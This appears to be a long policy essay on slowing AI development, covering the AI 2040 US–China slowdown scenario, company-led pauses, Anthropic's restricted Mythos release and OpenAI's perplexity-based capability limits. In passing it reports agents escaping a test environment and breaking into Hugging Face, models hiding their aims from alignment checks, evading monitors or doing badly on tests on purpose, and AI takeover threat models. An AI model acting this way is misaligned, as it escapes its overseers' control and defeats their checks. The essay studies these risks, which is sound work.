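In Plan E, hardly anyone tries, and the main job is to create some political will. Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of an AI takeover range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. He still thought most effort should go into Plans C and D, which makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important.

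In the first section's notation, Plan A provides H, a delay that binds everyone. Plan C provides no H, because the company uses up its lead while its rivals continue. The months Greenblatt assumed for Plan C look about right, since Chinese models are around seven months behind the American frontier, but another American company could easily be closer.

### What the United States and China would agree to

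In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a year-by-year story by Greenblatt and five co-authors of how Plan A might go. They recommend this path but don't expect it to come true. They assume that the American government makes good choices, while China and everyone else behave as they think those actors really would. In this scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 without a deal and in 2040 with one.

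The year 2030 comes from Thomas Larsen, who led the project. When he started, he gave roughly even odds that AI research would be fully automated by that year, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026). Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that he expected superintelligence sooner than that.

In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and in 2029 the president proposes a deal to China. The Chinese government accepts because it has the same worries about lost jobs, social disruption and uncontrollable AI, and because it fears what the United States might do if it reached superintelligence first. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, adds that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. (Alexander wrote parts of the scenario but isn't listed as an author.)

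The first year relies on crude measures that are easy to check:

- Companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents publicly declare them, and so do the factories and suppliers that sold them. Within a year the accounts cover every company with more than about 2,800.
- Each country sends inspectors to the other's data centres.
- Everyone stops training new models. Companies can keep running the models they have, and technicians fit devices that check that nobody is using those chips for training.

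By the end of 2029 most of the world has joined, and the members call themselves the Consortium. Research restarts in 2030 under new rules. Companies train models only in research data centres and publish nearly everything they do there, so that outside experts can object to a dangerous method before it spreads. Conversations with customers stay private and run in separate data centres, where slow connections between the chips make training very inefficient. Because the research is public, companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.

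The Consortium also tries to make progress by using larger clusters of chips, and to slow the discovery of better algorithms, because governments can switch off a data centre but can't take back an algorithm once people know it.

In AI 2040, AI keeps improving until 2035, when it matches or surpasses top human experts in every field. The Consortium then stops raising its capabilities for about five years and uses it to solve alignment. The AIs are confined to heavily guarded data centres during this time because nobody fully trusts them yet. People begin to trust them in 2039. In 2040 they make the handoff, letting AI systems take over developing and securing later AI systems, and the Consortium starts moving carefully towards superintelligence.

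The ten extra years consist of about five years of slowed progress and five years of pause. Life would change enormously in the meantime. In AI 2040's economic model, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032, and far fewer people have jobs by the late 2030s. Kokotajlo says governments would want to limit growth to one doubling a year.

### How many chips could stay hidden

Each side ends the first year confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. This is a very different standard from MIRI's treaty, which would make governments register every cluster larger than 16 H100s. If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001% of the world's total, as in the scenario, the total is about 280 million and the hidden 1% is 2.8 million. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, the figure used earlier for an H100, these chips could perform 10^26 operations in:

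10^26 / (2.8 × 10^6 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 89,000 seconds

That is about a day, if somebody could gather them all in one place. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less computing than this. Plan A therefore can't stop a determined government from secretly training a model like today's best. It relies on secret projects falling so far behind the public ones that they don't matter.

Kokotajlo offers a rule of thumb that helps to check this. Ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times as fast, so speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power. Suppose a leading company with a fifth of the world's chips (an invented share) would need a year to get from automated research to superintelligence. A secret project with 1% has a twentieth as many chips and would need:

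√20 ≈ 4.5 years

The project would take longer because it would first have to automate its research, but it could also read everything the public laboratories publish. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the total at more than a decade, even if China hides 1.5% of its chips. By either estimate, the Consortium has limited time.

Alexander gives two more reasons not to slow down further. One is that arms control agreements tend to fall apart. The START treaties lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely two years. The other is the falling cost of training, which also threatens MIRI's treaty.

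This last problem could become serious within the ten years. One reader in the AI Futures Project's announcement thread doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. If the normal rate is sixfold a year, half speed is about 2.4-fold, and over ten years the computing needed for a fixed capability falls by:

6^5 = 7,776

A model that took 10^26 operations to train at the start would then take 1.3 × 10^22, which 16 H100s could perform in about 23 days. Small clusters may benefit less from algorithmic progress than this estimate assumes, and the authors hope to slow that progress by much more than half. They first expected publication to cause some of the slowdown, since companies have less reason to invest in discoveries they must give away. According to a commenter in the same thread, co-author Romeo Dean has since agreed that most of the slowdown has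 to come from regulators.

### If one company has to do it alone

A supplement to *AI 2040*, by Greenblatt and Larsen, covers a version of Plan C. A responsible company is in front, its leaders will accept large costs to avoid a takeover, and rivals will overtake it within 1 to 12 months if it stops. Greenblatt and Larsen describe the supplement as a very rough draft. It divides the company's work into four phases:

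1. **Preparation.** This phase has already begun. It lasts until AI speeds up the labour that goes into AI research about threefold.
2. **Getting safety work from AI.** Models are now very useful for safety research and could also cause serious harm. The company keeps making them more capable while it uses them.
3. **The pause.** The company stops once its models could take over both AI research and safety research, if only people could trust them. It spends most of its lead on making them trustworthy.
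4. **After the handoff.** The AIs run the project, and people in the company no longer need an overall strategy of their own.

The company pauses late because better models get more safety work done in each month of the pause. Carlsmith makes a similar argument for saving restraint until the "sweet spot". Greenblatt and Larsen would stop earlier if the company had an unusually long lead, or if it couldn't keep models of that ability under control.

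They also want the company to keep part of its lead for the fourth phase, because it will still have rivals. If the AIs find a way to align superintelligence that takes few extra resources, the company can share it and competitors will probably use it. If the method takes many, competitors who are racing hard will ignore it. The AIs would then have to stay ahead of those competitors, or the company would have to stop them through regulation or sabotage. A successful handoff produces a safe researcher (R), but that researcher still needs time before it can protect anyone (D).

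Greenblatt and Larsen write that misaligned AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of this plan. They recommend it only for a company that can't get more time, and they expect real companies to do worse. They guess that companies will make models too capable too early and then put off a deliberate handoff because they want to stay involved. People would then lose track of what the AIs were doing, and the handoff would happen without anyone deciding on it.

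A company that can't make its AIs trustworthy could instead stop and let its rivals overtake it, then give them whatever safety methods it has found. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that a chief executive would agree to this. The company could also try to emulate human brains in software, as Soares has proposed. Emulated people could think as fast as AI, so nobody would have to trust an AI's judgment on work that is hard to check. Greenblatt guesses, with "very low confidence", that emulation would take three to five years once powerful AI is available, with an effort that might cost trillions of dollars.

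That is far longer than any lead a company has, and the supplement calls brain emulation almost hopeless under Plan C. Under Plan A, the pause from 2035 to 2040 would be just long enough. Some readers wanted the scenario to do more with enhanced human intelligence, as Soares and Yudkowsky do. One of the scenario's authors replied that raising most people's intelligence substantially would take at least 40 years, and that enhanced people might build superintelligence faster.

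### How much research a lead buys

A short lead sounds less hopeless if AI makes researchers faster. Suppose a company pauses for six months and AI makes its safety research three times as fast. The company then gets:

6 months × 3 = 18 months of ordinary work

Plan A provides 120 calendar months. AI would have to make research 20 times as fast to fit 120 months of ordinary work into a six-month pause. But AI would speed up research under Plan A too, and at equal speed Plan A would allow 20 times as much research as the pause.

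The threefold figure is the point at which the second phase begins, and AI should be more useful by the time of the pause. But it applies to labour, and some research doesn't get faster when labour does. Researchers have to wait for training runs to finish, and people have to understand a result before they bet everything on it. If a share q of the work stays at its old speed and the rest becomes s times as fast, the overall speed-up is:

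1 / (q + (1 − q)/s)

If a quarter of the work continues at the old speed and the rest goes three times as fast, the overall speed-up is twofold. Even if AI did the rest instantly, the speed-up could not exceed fourfold.

| Time available | Everything 3 times as fast | A quarter at the old speed | Same, with the rest instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| 6 months | 18 months | 12 months | 24 months |
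| 12 months | 36 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 120 months | 360 months | 240 months | 480 months |

The quarter is an invented figure, but any realistic share makes a short pause look much worse. A company with six months also has to keep some of that time for after the handoff. If it keeps one month, the figure in the second column falls from 12 months of work to 10.

Some problems appear only with time, so speeding up the work can't replace years of experience with the same model. Under Plan A, people could watch the same models for years, in many companies and countries, before trusting them with work on their successors.

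### Whether AI can do the research

AI can already do some alignment research very well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026), AI agents at Anthropic worked on ten measurable problems in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

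Researchers already know how to measure success on these problems, so an agent can try hundreds of methods and keep whichever scores best. But at the handoff, people need to find out whether a model is hiding something, and a model that hides its aims well will also get a good score. The study is therefore strong evidence that AI can speed up part of the work, but weak evidence that it could manage the whole project.

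Models are much worse at judging research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which was better. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for a coin toss. Newer models haven't improved on this. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two of them scored near chance and one scored below it.

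Small differences in judgment can add up over a long project. Suppose a project succeeds only if the researcher picks the better option five times in a row, and each choice is independent. With 77% accuracy, the project succeeds 27% of the time, and with 60% accuracy, 8% of the time. Real projects can recover from bad choices, and the experts who judged which options were better may be wrong. But an AI with poor judgment could spend a six-month pause on the wrong problem, leaving no time to start again.

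People could keep making these choices and leave the experiments to AI. A pause would probably work this way if it happened soon, and AI wouldn't speed up the part of the work that depends on human judgment. Plan A allows enough time for that. But Alexander imagines billions of AIs doing tens of billions of researcher-years of work, and people could review only a tiny fraction of it. If the AIs all shared the same bad judgment, having more of them wouldn't help much.

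Nate Soares of MIRI has a similar objection to Plan A. In remarks collected by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he calls the plan the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but expects people and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks that probably nobody can safely reach superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people wouldn't listen if told so. He hopes Plan A would produce enough alarming evidence for world leaders to switch to a full halt.

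### Whether the deal would hold

*AI 2040* focuses mostly on making cheating visible. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that this solves only part of the problem. Inspectors can find out whether a country has broken a rule, but they can't give it a reason to stay in the agreement after its leaders, technology or relative power have changed. Each side would also have to trust the original chip declarations, the monitoring devices, and the other side's promise not to use inspections for spying.

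*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, points out that the deal has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while people use it. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, make threats and yell at each other until China gives in. The critic doubts that either country would sign such an agreement, given what could happen if neither president gave in.

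America and China could agree to "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country builds its new data centres where the other could easily seize them, with America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada, and both hold switches that can destroy the new chips. If the deal collapses, the owners destroy their own data centres before the rival arrives, leaving everyone with roughly the chips they had at the start.

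AI 2040 includes this because Plan A would otherwise make a later race much more dangerous. In the scenario, the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, about 214 times as many as in 2029. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought compares the extra chips to dry tinder. By Kokotajlo's rule, they would make research go about 15 times as fast. A takeoff that would have taken a year in 2029 would take 25 days, which leaves no time for a useful pause.

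The critic thinks the threat would work less well than nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect missiles in flight, but the only warning of a dangerous AI project might come from a panel of experts who disagree with each other. A country might also destroy the chips for an unrelated reason, such as its own economy depending on them less.

One author replied that the team had discussed how much structure to propose and would gladly adopt a better set of rules if somebody wrote one. The author also argued that open research and a shared threat would improve on the present race even if governments had to improvise the rest. That's a fair argument that the deal would help, but it doesn't give either government a reason to sign.

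China might not see the need for a deal. The critic puts the American lead at about eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, industrial robots, electricity generation and many other areas, so its leaders may not believe they are about to lose everything. The author agrees that this would weaken the case for China wanting a deal, but thinks it would give the United States more reason to want one. Mowshowitz also reports a worry that China would accept equality with the United States but never an agreement that kept it in second place. If so, he doubts any terms could satisfy both sides, though he adds that many treaties looked impossible until governments signed them.

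### Objections to slowing down, and to slowing down too little

Many critics don't think superintelligence is close enough to justify any of this. The journalist Timothy Lee found the scenario highly implausible because he doesn't believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful, as the scenario assumes. Maxwell Tabarrok argued that a pause in 2023 would have taught nobody how to make Claude Mythos safe, and that companies will keep improving alignment because customers want products that follow instructions. Larsen answered that Plan A is more than a pause, because companies would first move quickly to AI as capable as top human experts and only then stop.

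Tabarrok is right that researchers learn a lot from having better models, which is also why Greenblatt and Larsen would pause late. But customers mostly reward good behaviour they can see, so a company has much less commercial reason to find out whether its model would still behave well when nobody can check.

Ramez Naam, who also doubts that AI progress is as fast as METR's tests suggest, called the plan's controls on computing an unintended recipe for authoritarianism. The LessWrong critic objected more specifically to its limits on privacy. The plan would let companies run consumer AI without keeping records on up to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while as many as 100 billion could run without that protection. That is about one chip in a million, in a world where nearly all important work passes through AI. The author replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private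 share, and that governments and companies could spy more easily in a race, where fewer people would know what the AIs were doing.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, isn't sure which side is right about how fast AI will advance. He suggests that both sides agree now on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, and become more open to a slowdown if enough of them appear. Sceptics could accept this because they expect the signs never to appear. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the promise, since developers have already pressed ahead after several events that people once considered obvious alarms.

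Other critics want Plan A to go further. One reader of the announcement asked why governments that could agree to Plan A wouldn't also destroy the chip factories and the machines that equip them. Rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years, so if the deal collapsed, a race would no longer start immediately. One author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about secret projects. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips gives its owner little advantage in a world with billions of chips, but it could be decisive in a world with hardly any others.

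Richard Ngo, whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise drafts, objected to the emphasis on a race with China. He thinks domestic politics will make both governments cautious, and that describing the situation as a race makes a race more likely. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo may be right. AI 2040 used the term because policymakers in Washington already do.

### The odds and the dates

Hamamoto gives the authors' own comparison of the plans, mostly by Eli Lifland. It assumes somebody attempts each plan starting in early 2029. "Takeoff" here means the time from AI that can automate coding to AI that could take over the world.

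| Plan | What happens | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree on a verified slowdown | 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI programme and spends the extra lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The US regulates its own companies | 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
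| D | Companies race | 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. They are also much more pessimistic than Greenblatt's 2025 estimates. Lifland gives Plan A a 72% chance of avoiding takeover, which implies a 28% risk, while Greenblatt put the risk at 7%. Part of the difference may be that Lifland averages over good and bad ways of carrying out each plan.

Plans C and D differ by only about five weeks of takeoff, yet Lifland thinks Plan C raises the chance of avoiding takeover by 15 percentage points. Five weeks alone can hardly explain that, so most of the benefit presumably comes from how much of the company's effort goes into safety. That would be encouraging, because a company can change this without anyone else's agreement.

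Kokotajlo has become slightly more hopeful since the scenario came out. According to his interviewer at Lawfare, he raised the chance of Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered the chance of Plan D from 30% to 20% after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. About 1,000 employees of AI companies had also signed a petition asking for governments to be able to slow AI development and coordinate this internationally. Kokotajlo said OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. His original 15% was at the top of the range he and his co-authors gave, so the others were probably less optimistic. He testified before a US Senate subcommittee in September, but neither government has adopted Plan A.

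The deal in AI 2040 also comes too late if its authors' latest forecasts are right. Negotiations begin in 2029, at least a year after they now expect a superhuman AI researcher. If an unrestrained takeoff lasts about a year, as Lifland estimates, an AI able to take over the world could exist before the two presidents had agreed on anything.

Kokotajlo already regretted that nothing important happens in the scenario until China signs. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, because this is easier and China is more likely to join a system that already works. The AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for such rules in August. In the table, domestic regulation is Plan C+, which adds only about half a year to the takeoff, so it would have to lead to an agreement fairly quickly.

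The equipment for checking an agreement isn't ready either. Alexander estimates that engineers need one to two years to finish the devices that would monitor data centres. If they worked at full speed from December 2026, the devices would be ready between December 2027 and December 2028. An agreement reached in 2027 would have to start with chip declarations and human inspectors.

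## Restricted releases and proposed limits on capability

Companies can hold back their own models without waiting for inspectors or a treaty, and Anthropic has already tried it. On April 7, 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with much better hacking skills than its predecessors, and gave it only to selected organisations that could use it to repair their software. In November, OpenAI's leaders went further and proposed limits on how capable AI may become. Anthropic was trying to make good use of the time a dangerous capability takes to spread (S in the first section's notation), while OpenAI's proposal would lengthen the delay before anyone has the capability (H).

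### Project Glasswing

A model that can break into software can also be used to find flaws for the software's owners to fix, so Anthropic wanted the owners to have it before attackers did. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among its launch partners. Together they maintain software that billions of people depend on.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
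|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview; about 50 organisations get access |
| June 2 | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations and reports more than 10,000 serious flaws found so far |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
| After the June launch | The US government orders Anthropic to suspend access to both, and later lets it restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations |

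Ten thousand flaws in eight weeks is about 25 a week for each of the first partners. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the organisations that joined in June came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on a typical partner's code could affect more than 100 million people. The post does not give the number of flaws the partners had repaired, and it describes checking, reporting and patching them as the new bottleneck.

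The same post says that general access to Mythos-level capabilities would need highly robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. A week later Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Outsiders had little way to tell whether the safeguards had been closer to ready than the post suggested or Anthropic had settled for something weaker than it had described.

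### How large the jump was

Restricting Mythos Preview was only worthwhile if it could do things that attackers couldn't already do with other models. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of hacking benchmarks, and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, foxphilip reports that some people went further, arguing that small open models can do similar things with the right setup.

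Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, published in June, reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, and well past GPT-5.5, at writing working attacks that use software flaws. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, because Glasswing's partners also started spending much more on the search. They would presumably have found many extra flaws with an older model too, if they had run it for as many hours.

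Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes continued improvement on "capture the flag" puzzles, which test single hacking skills, and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. This fits Epoch's conclusion fairly well. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* adds that Claude Opus 4.6 had already been a notable jump in February, and Anthropic had put that model on general sale.

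If Epoch is right, the skill that improved most was building working attacks, which attackers need more than defenders do. An owner can repair a flaw without a working attack, though one helps show which flaws are urgent. This would make the case for restricting Mythos Preview stronger than the sceptics acknowledge, but it would also make the 10,000 flaws poor evidence of how unusual the model was.

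### How long a head start the defenders had

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argued that governments can't keep a capability scarce for long, because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling and controls would have to become increasingly intrusive. She argued that they should instead expect it to spread and use the buffer to prepare. Glasswing comes close to testing this idea, though a company ran it rather than a government.

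The developer only partly controls how long the buffer lasts. Anthropic could end it early by releasing the model or failing to prevent its theft, but could do little to extend it because rivals were building similar models. On June 2, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards.

| What would end the head start | Date | Time since April 7 |
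|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, if attackers can get round its safeguards | June 9, 2026 | 63 days |
| Rivals who kept improving at the earlier trend | Early November 2026 | 7 months |
| Many other companies, on Anthropic's forecast | December 2026 to June 2027 | 8 to 14 months |

For the organisations that joined on June 2, each figure is eight weeks shorter, which leaves them a single week before Fable 5.

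The most important date is when an open-weight model first matches Mythos Preview, because nobody can withdraw such a model or control who uses it. That date is hard to estimate. Open-weight models have trailed the frontier by about three months on average, and adding that lag to the November date gives February 2027. This seems a better guess than July 2026, which the average lag alone would give, because Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend in writing attacks and followers should need longer than usual to match it. Defenders would then have a head start of about ten months over people with unrestricted access to such a model.

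### How long patches take

Someone has to confirm each flaw, report it to whoever maintains the code, write a patch and test it. Then every operator has to install it. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch was released to fix half of the flaws on a US government list, and that 8% were still open after a year. Attackers were already using every flaw on that list, so operators had more reason than usual to hurry.

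The 8% is more worrying than the 55 days. If half of the remaining flaws disappeared every 55 days, the share left after a year would be:

2^(−365/55) ≈ 1%

The real figure is eight times as high, so some operators must be far slower than the rest.

Suppose a Glasswing partner found a flaw on May 7 and the maintainers needed 60 days (an invented figure) to check it and publish a patch. The patch would come out on July 6, and at Verizon's pace half of the affected systems would have it by August 30. That is 82 days after Fable 5's release, about two months before rivals would catch up on the earlier trend, and five or six months before the February guess for open-weight models. In July 2027, after the latest date in Anthropic's forecast, 8% of systems would still be vulnerable.

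A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, since they can compare the old code with the new. Microsoft fixed a Windows flaw in March 2017, and 59 days later the WannaCry attack used it to infect more than 200,000 computers whose owners hadn't installed the fix. A model that is good at writing attacks makes it easier to exploit a flaw revealed by a patch, so operators who are slow to install patches could be in more danger for a while after Glasswing than before it.

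Glasswing therefore probably helped most with software that a few large companies can update themselves, such as cloud services, browsers and phones. For these, a head start of seven to ten months is plenty. It would have helped least with organizations that update slowly, such as water plants and hospitals. Anthropic says partners now also use the model to write patches, and that it will shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. If AI cut the 60 days in the example to 10, half of the systems would have the patch by July 11, but the other half would still be waiting for their own technicians to install it.

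Glasswing was also small. About 200 organisations had access by June, while Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will need the best tools. Even if only 100,000 need them, Glasswing had reached 0.2% of that number, although its partners' repairs also protect many others who use the same code. Patching removes one flaw at a time, so the work starts again with each stronger model, whereas a proof of the kind ARIA is funding rules out a whole class of flaws at once.

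Meanwhile, Anthropic kept developing stronger models. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's own charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November, and the last is well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. A restricted release keeps a capability from the public for some months but doesn't slow the arrival of the next one. Dangers that arise inside the laboratory, such as a model escaping during testing, don't depend on a release.

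### What perplexity measures

OpenAI's proposal covers development as well as release. *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30 by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, sets out two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that a company should have to show it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each successive threshold.

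A limit needs a measure, and OpenAI suggests perplexity. It scores how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. The second stage, in which developers reward the model for results, is called reinforcement learning. To calculate perplexity, take the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, average the negative logarithms, and undo the logarithm:

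perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

Suppose a model assigned probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens in a text. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, so the perplexity is exp(1.39), or 4, which is the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model might have assigned the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a perplexity of about 2.5, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

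In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the company's figures as log-perplexity, which is the average before the last step in calculating perplexity. The two right-hand columns convert these figures, assuming he used natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
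| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | about 50% |

These small differences multiply over a long text. Over 100 tokens, the model that scores 0.76 gives the correct passage a probability about ten billion times as high as GPT-3.5 does, since exp(100 × 0.23) is about 10^10.

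A perplexity limit can stay fixed because the score directly reflects improvements in training methods, whereas regulators would have to keep lowering a compute limit as training becomes more efficient. Perplexity can also be measured before reinforcement learning begins, so a company could stop before turning the model into an agent.

It is much less clear where the limit should go. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. OpenAI says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's post includes no number, no one to check compliance, and no consequences for a company that breaks the rules. Downes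 (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the post, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That's too harsh on a proposal this new, though it would be fair if OpenAI never gave a number.

### What a perplexity limit would miss

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He published the company's scores and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks to using this one as a limit.

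One is that perplexity doesn't measure anything a model learns in the second stage. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, says that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining score, yet GPT-4o gets 127 on Anthropic's internal scale of general ability and o1 gets 142.5. It also reports that GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

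In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, measured the perplexity of each one's base model, and fitted a line that predicts ability from perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, ability rose by 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best open-weight models rose by 13.3 points a year, so progress would have continued at 52% of its normal speed (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). He concludes that a perplexity limit could at most halve the pace of progress if closed models behave similarly, which he isn't sure of.

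Halving the pace would still be valuable. At METR's current doubling rate, the time horizon reaches a working year in about 22 months, in autumn 2028. At 52% of that speed, it would take 43 months, until mid-2030. Under Ivanov's range, the date would fall between spring 2029 and early 2032. A slower pace would also widen F − R, the gap between useful models and dangerous ones.

These dates assume that companies wouldn't respond to a limit, but they would. Kaplan's second objection is that they could deliberately make the score worse with almost no downside. Ivanov's example is a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite however capable it is, because a Z eventually appears in the test text and the model gave it a probability of zero. A less obvious trick would be to halve the probability of every plausible token and spread the remaining probability over nonsense tokens.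 This adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the log-perplexity. A model at 0.76 would then score 1.45, far worse than GPT-3.5, while still ranking the plausible tokens in the same order.

An inspector with access to the model could catch something that crude by retraining it briefly and measuring again. Honest differences between companies may be harder to handle, because each company cuts text into tokens in its own way. If one model splits a passage into 1,000 tokens and scores 0.76 per token, an equally good model that splits it into 800 longer tokens scores 0.95 and looks weaker than GPT-4. Inspectors could fix this by scoring per character, as long as everyone used the same test text and no company had trained on it. Some critics also worried that OpenAI's test text was mostly code, which recent models see more of in training. Ivanov tried web text, code and a mixture of other material, and the choice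 hardly changed his result.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach models unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, which reward models for completing tasks, and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. If he's right, a perplexity limit could make models less capable but also less trustworthy, which would be a bad trade-off for a stabilization system.

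He would track three things alongside perplexity: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but harder to measure. METR has already had to replace its tasks because the best models became too capable for them, and a model that is good at evading monitors might also deliberately do badly on a test. Perplexity at least remains usable as models improve. Using all four measures and applying whichever limit is strictest seems sensible, but companies would have to agree on four limits instead of one.

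### What could hold a limit in place

A company's own promise is the easiest limit to adopt and to drop. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, and critics brought up that decision again in November, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Dalrymple's waiting game makes the decision easy to understand, because a player who waits alone gets the worst result. OpenAI did pause alone in September, halting training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a test environment. It says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and gives that as a reason to want shared rules.

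Six American AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29 that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Altman has suggested that talks about perplexity could build on it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". That isn't a promising basis for a limit that costs money. But the White House was considering giving the accord legal force, as Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports, and a binding version could include a limit.

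Until then, companies that agree on a limit risk being sued, because American antitrust law can prohibit competitors from agreeing to hold back what they sell. On September 18 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

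In November the US Chamber of Commerce put the question to antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help by telling companies which kinds of cooperation the government wouldn't challenge, but it wouldn't bind private customers like those who filed the September suit. Pachocki's proposal may partly avoid the problem because, as Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt the common limits individually. US law generally allows a company to copy its rivals as long as they haven't agreed to it. But a court might not treat a publicly coordinated limit as independent copying, and the customers are already arguing that public statements are enough to show an agreement.

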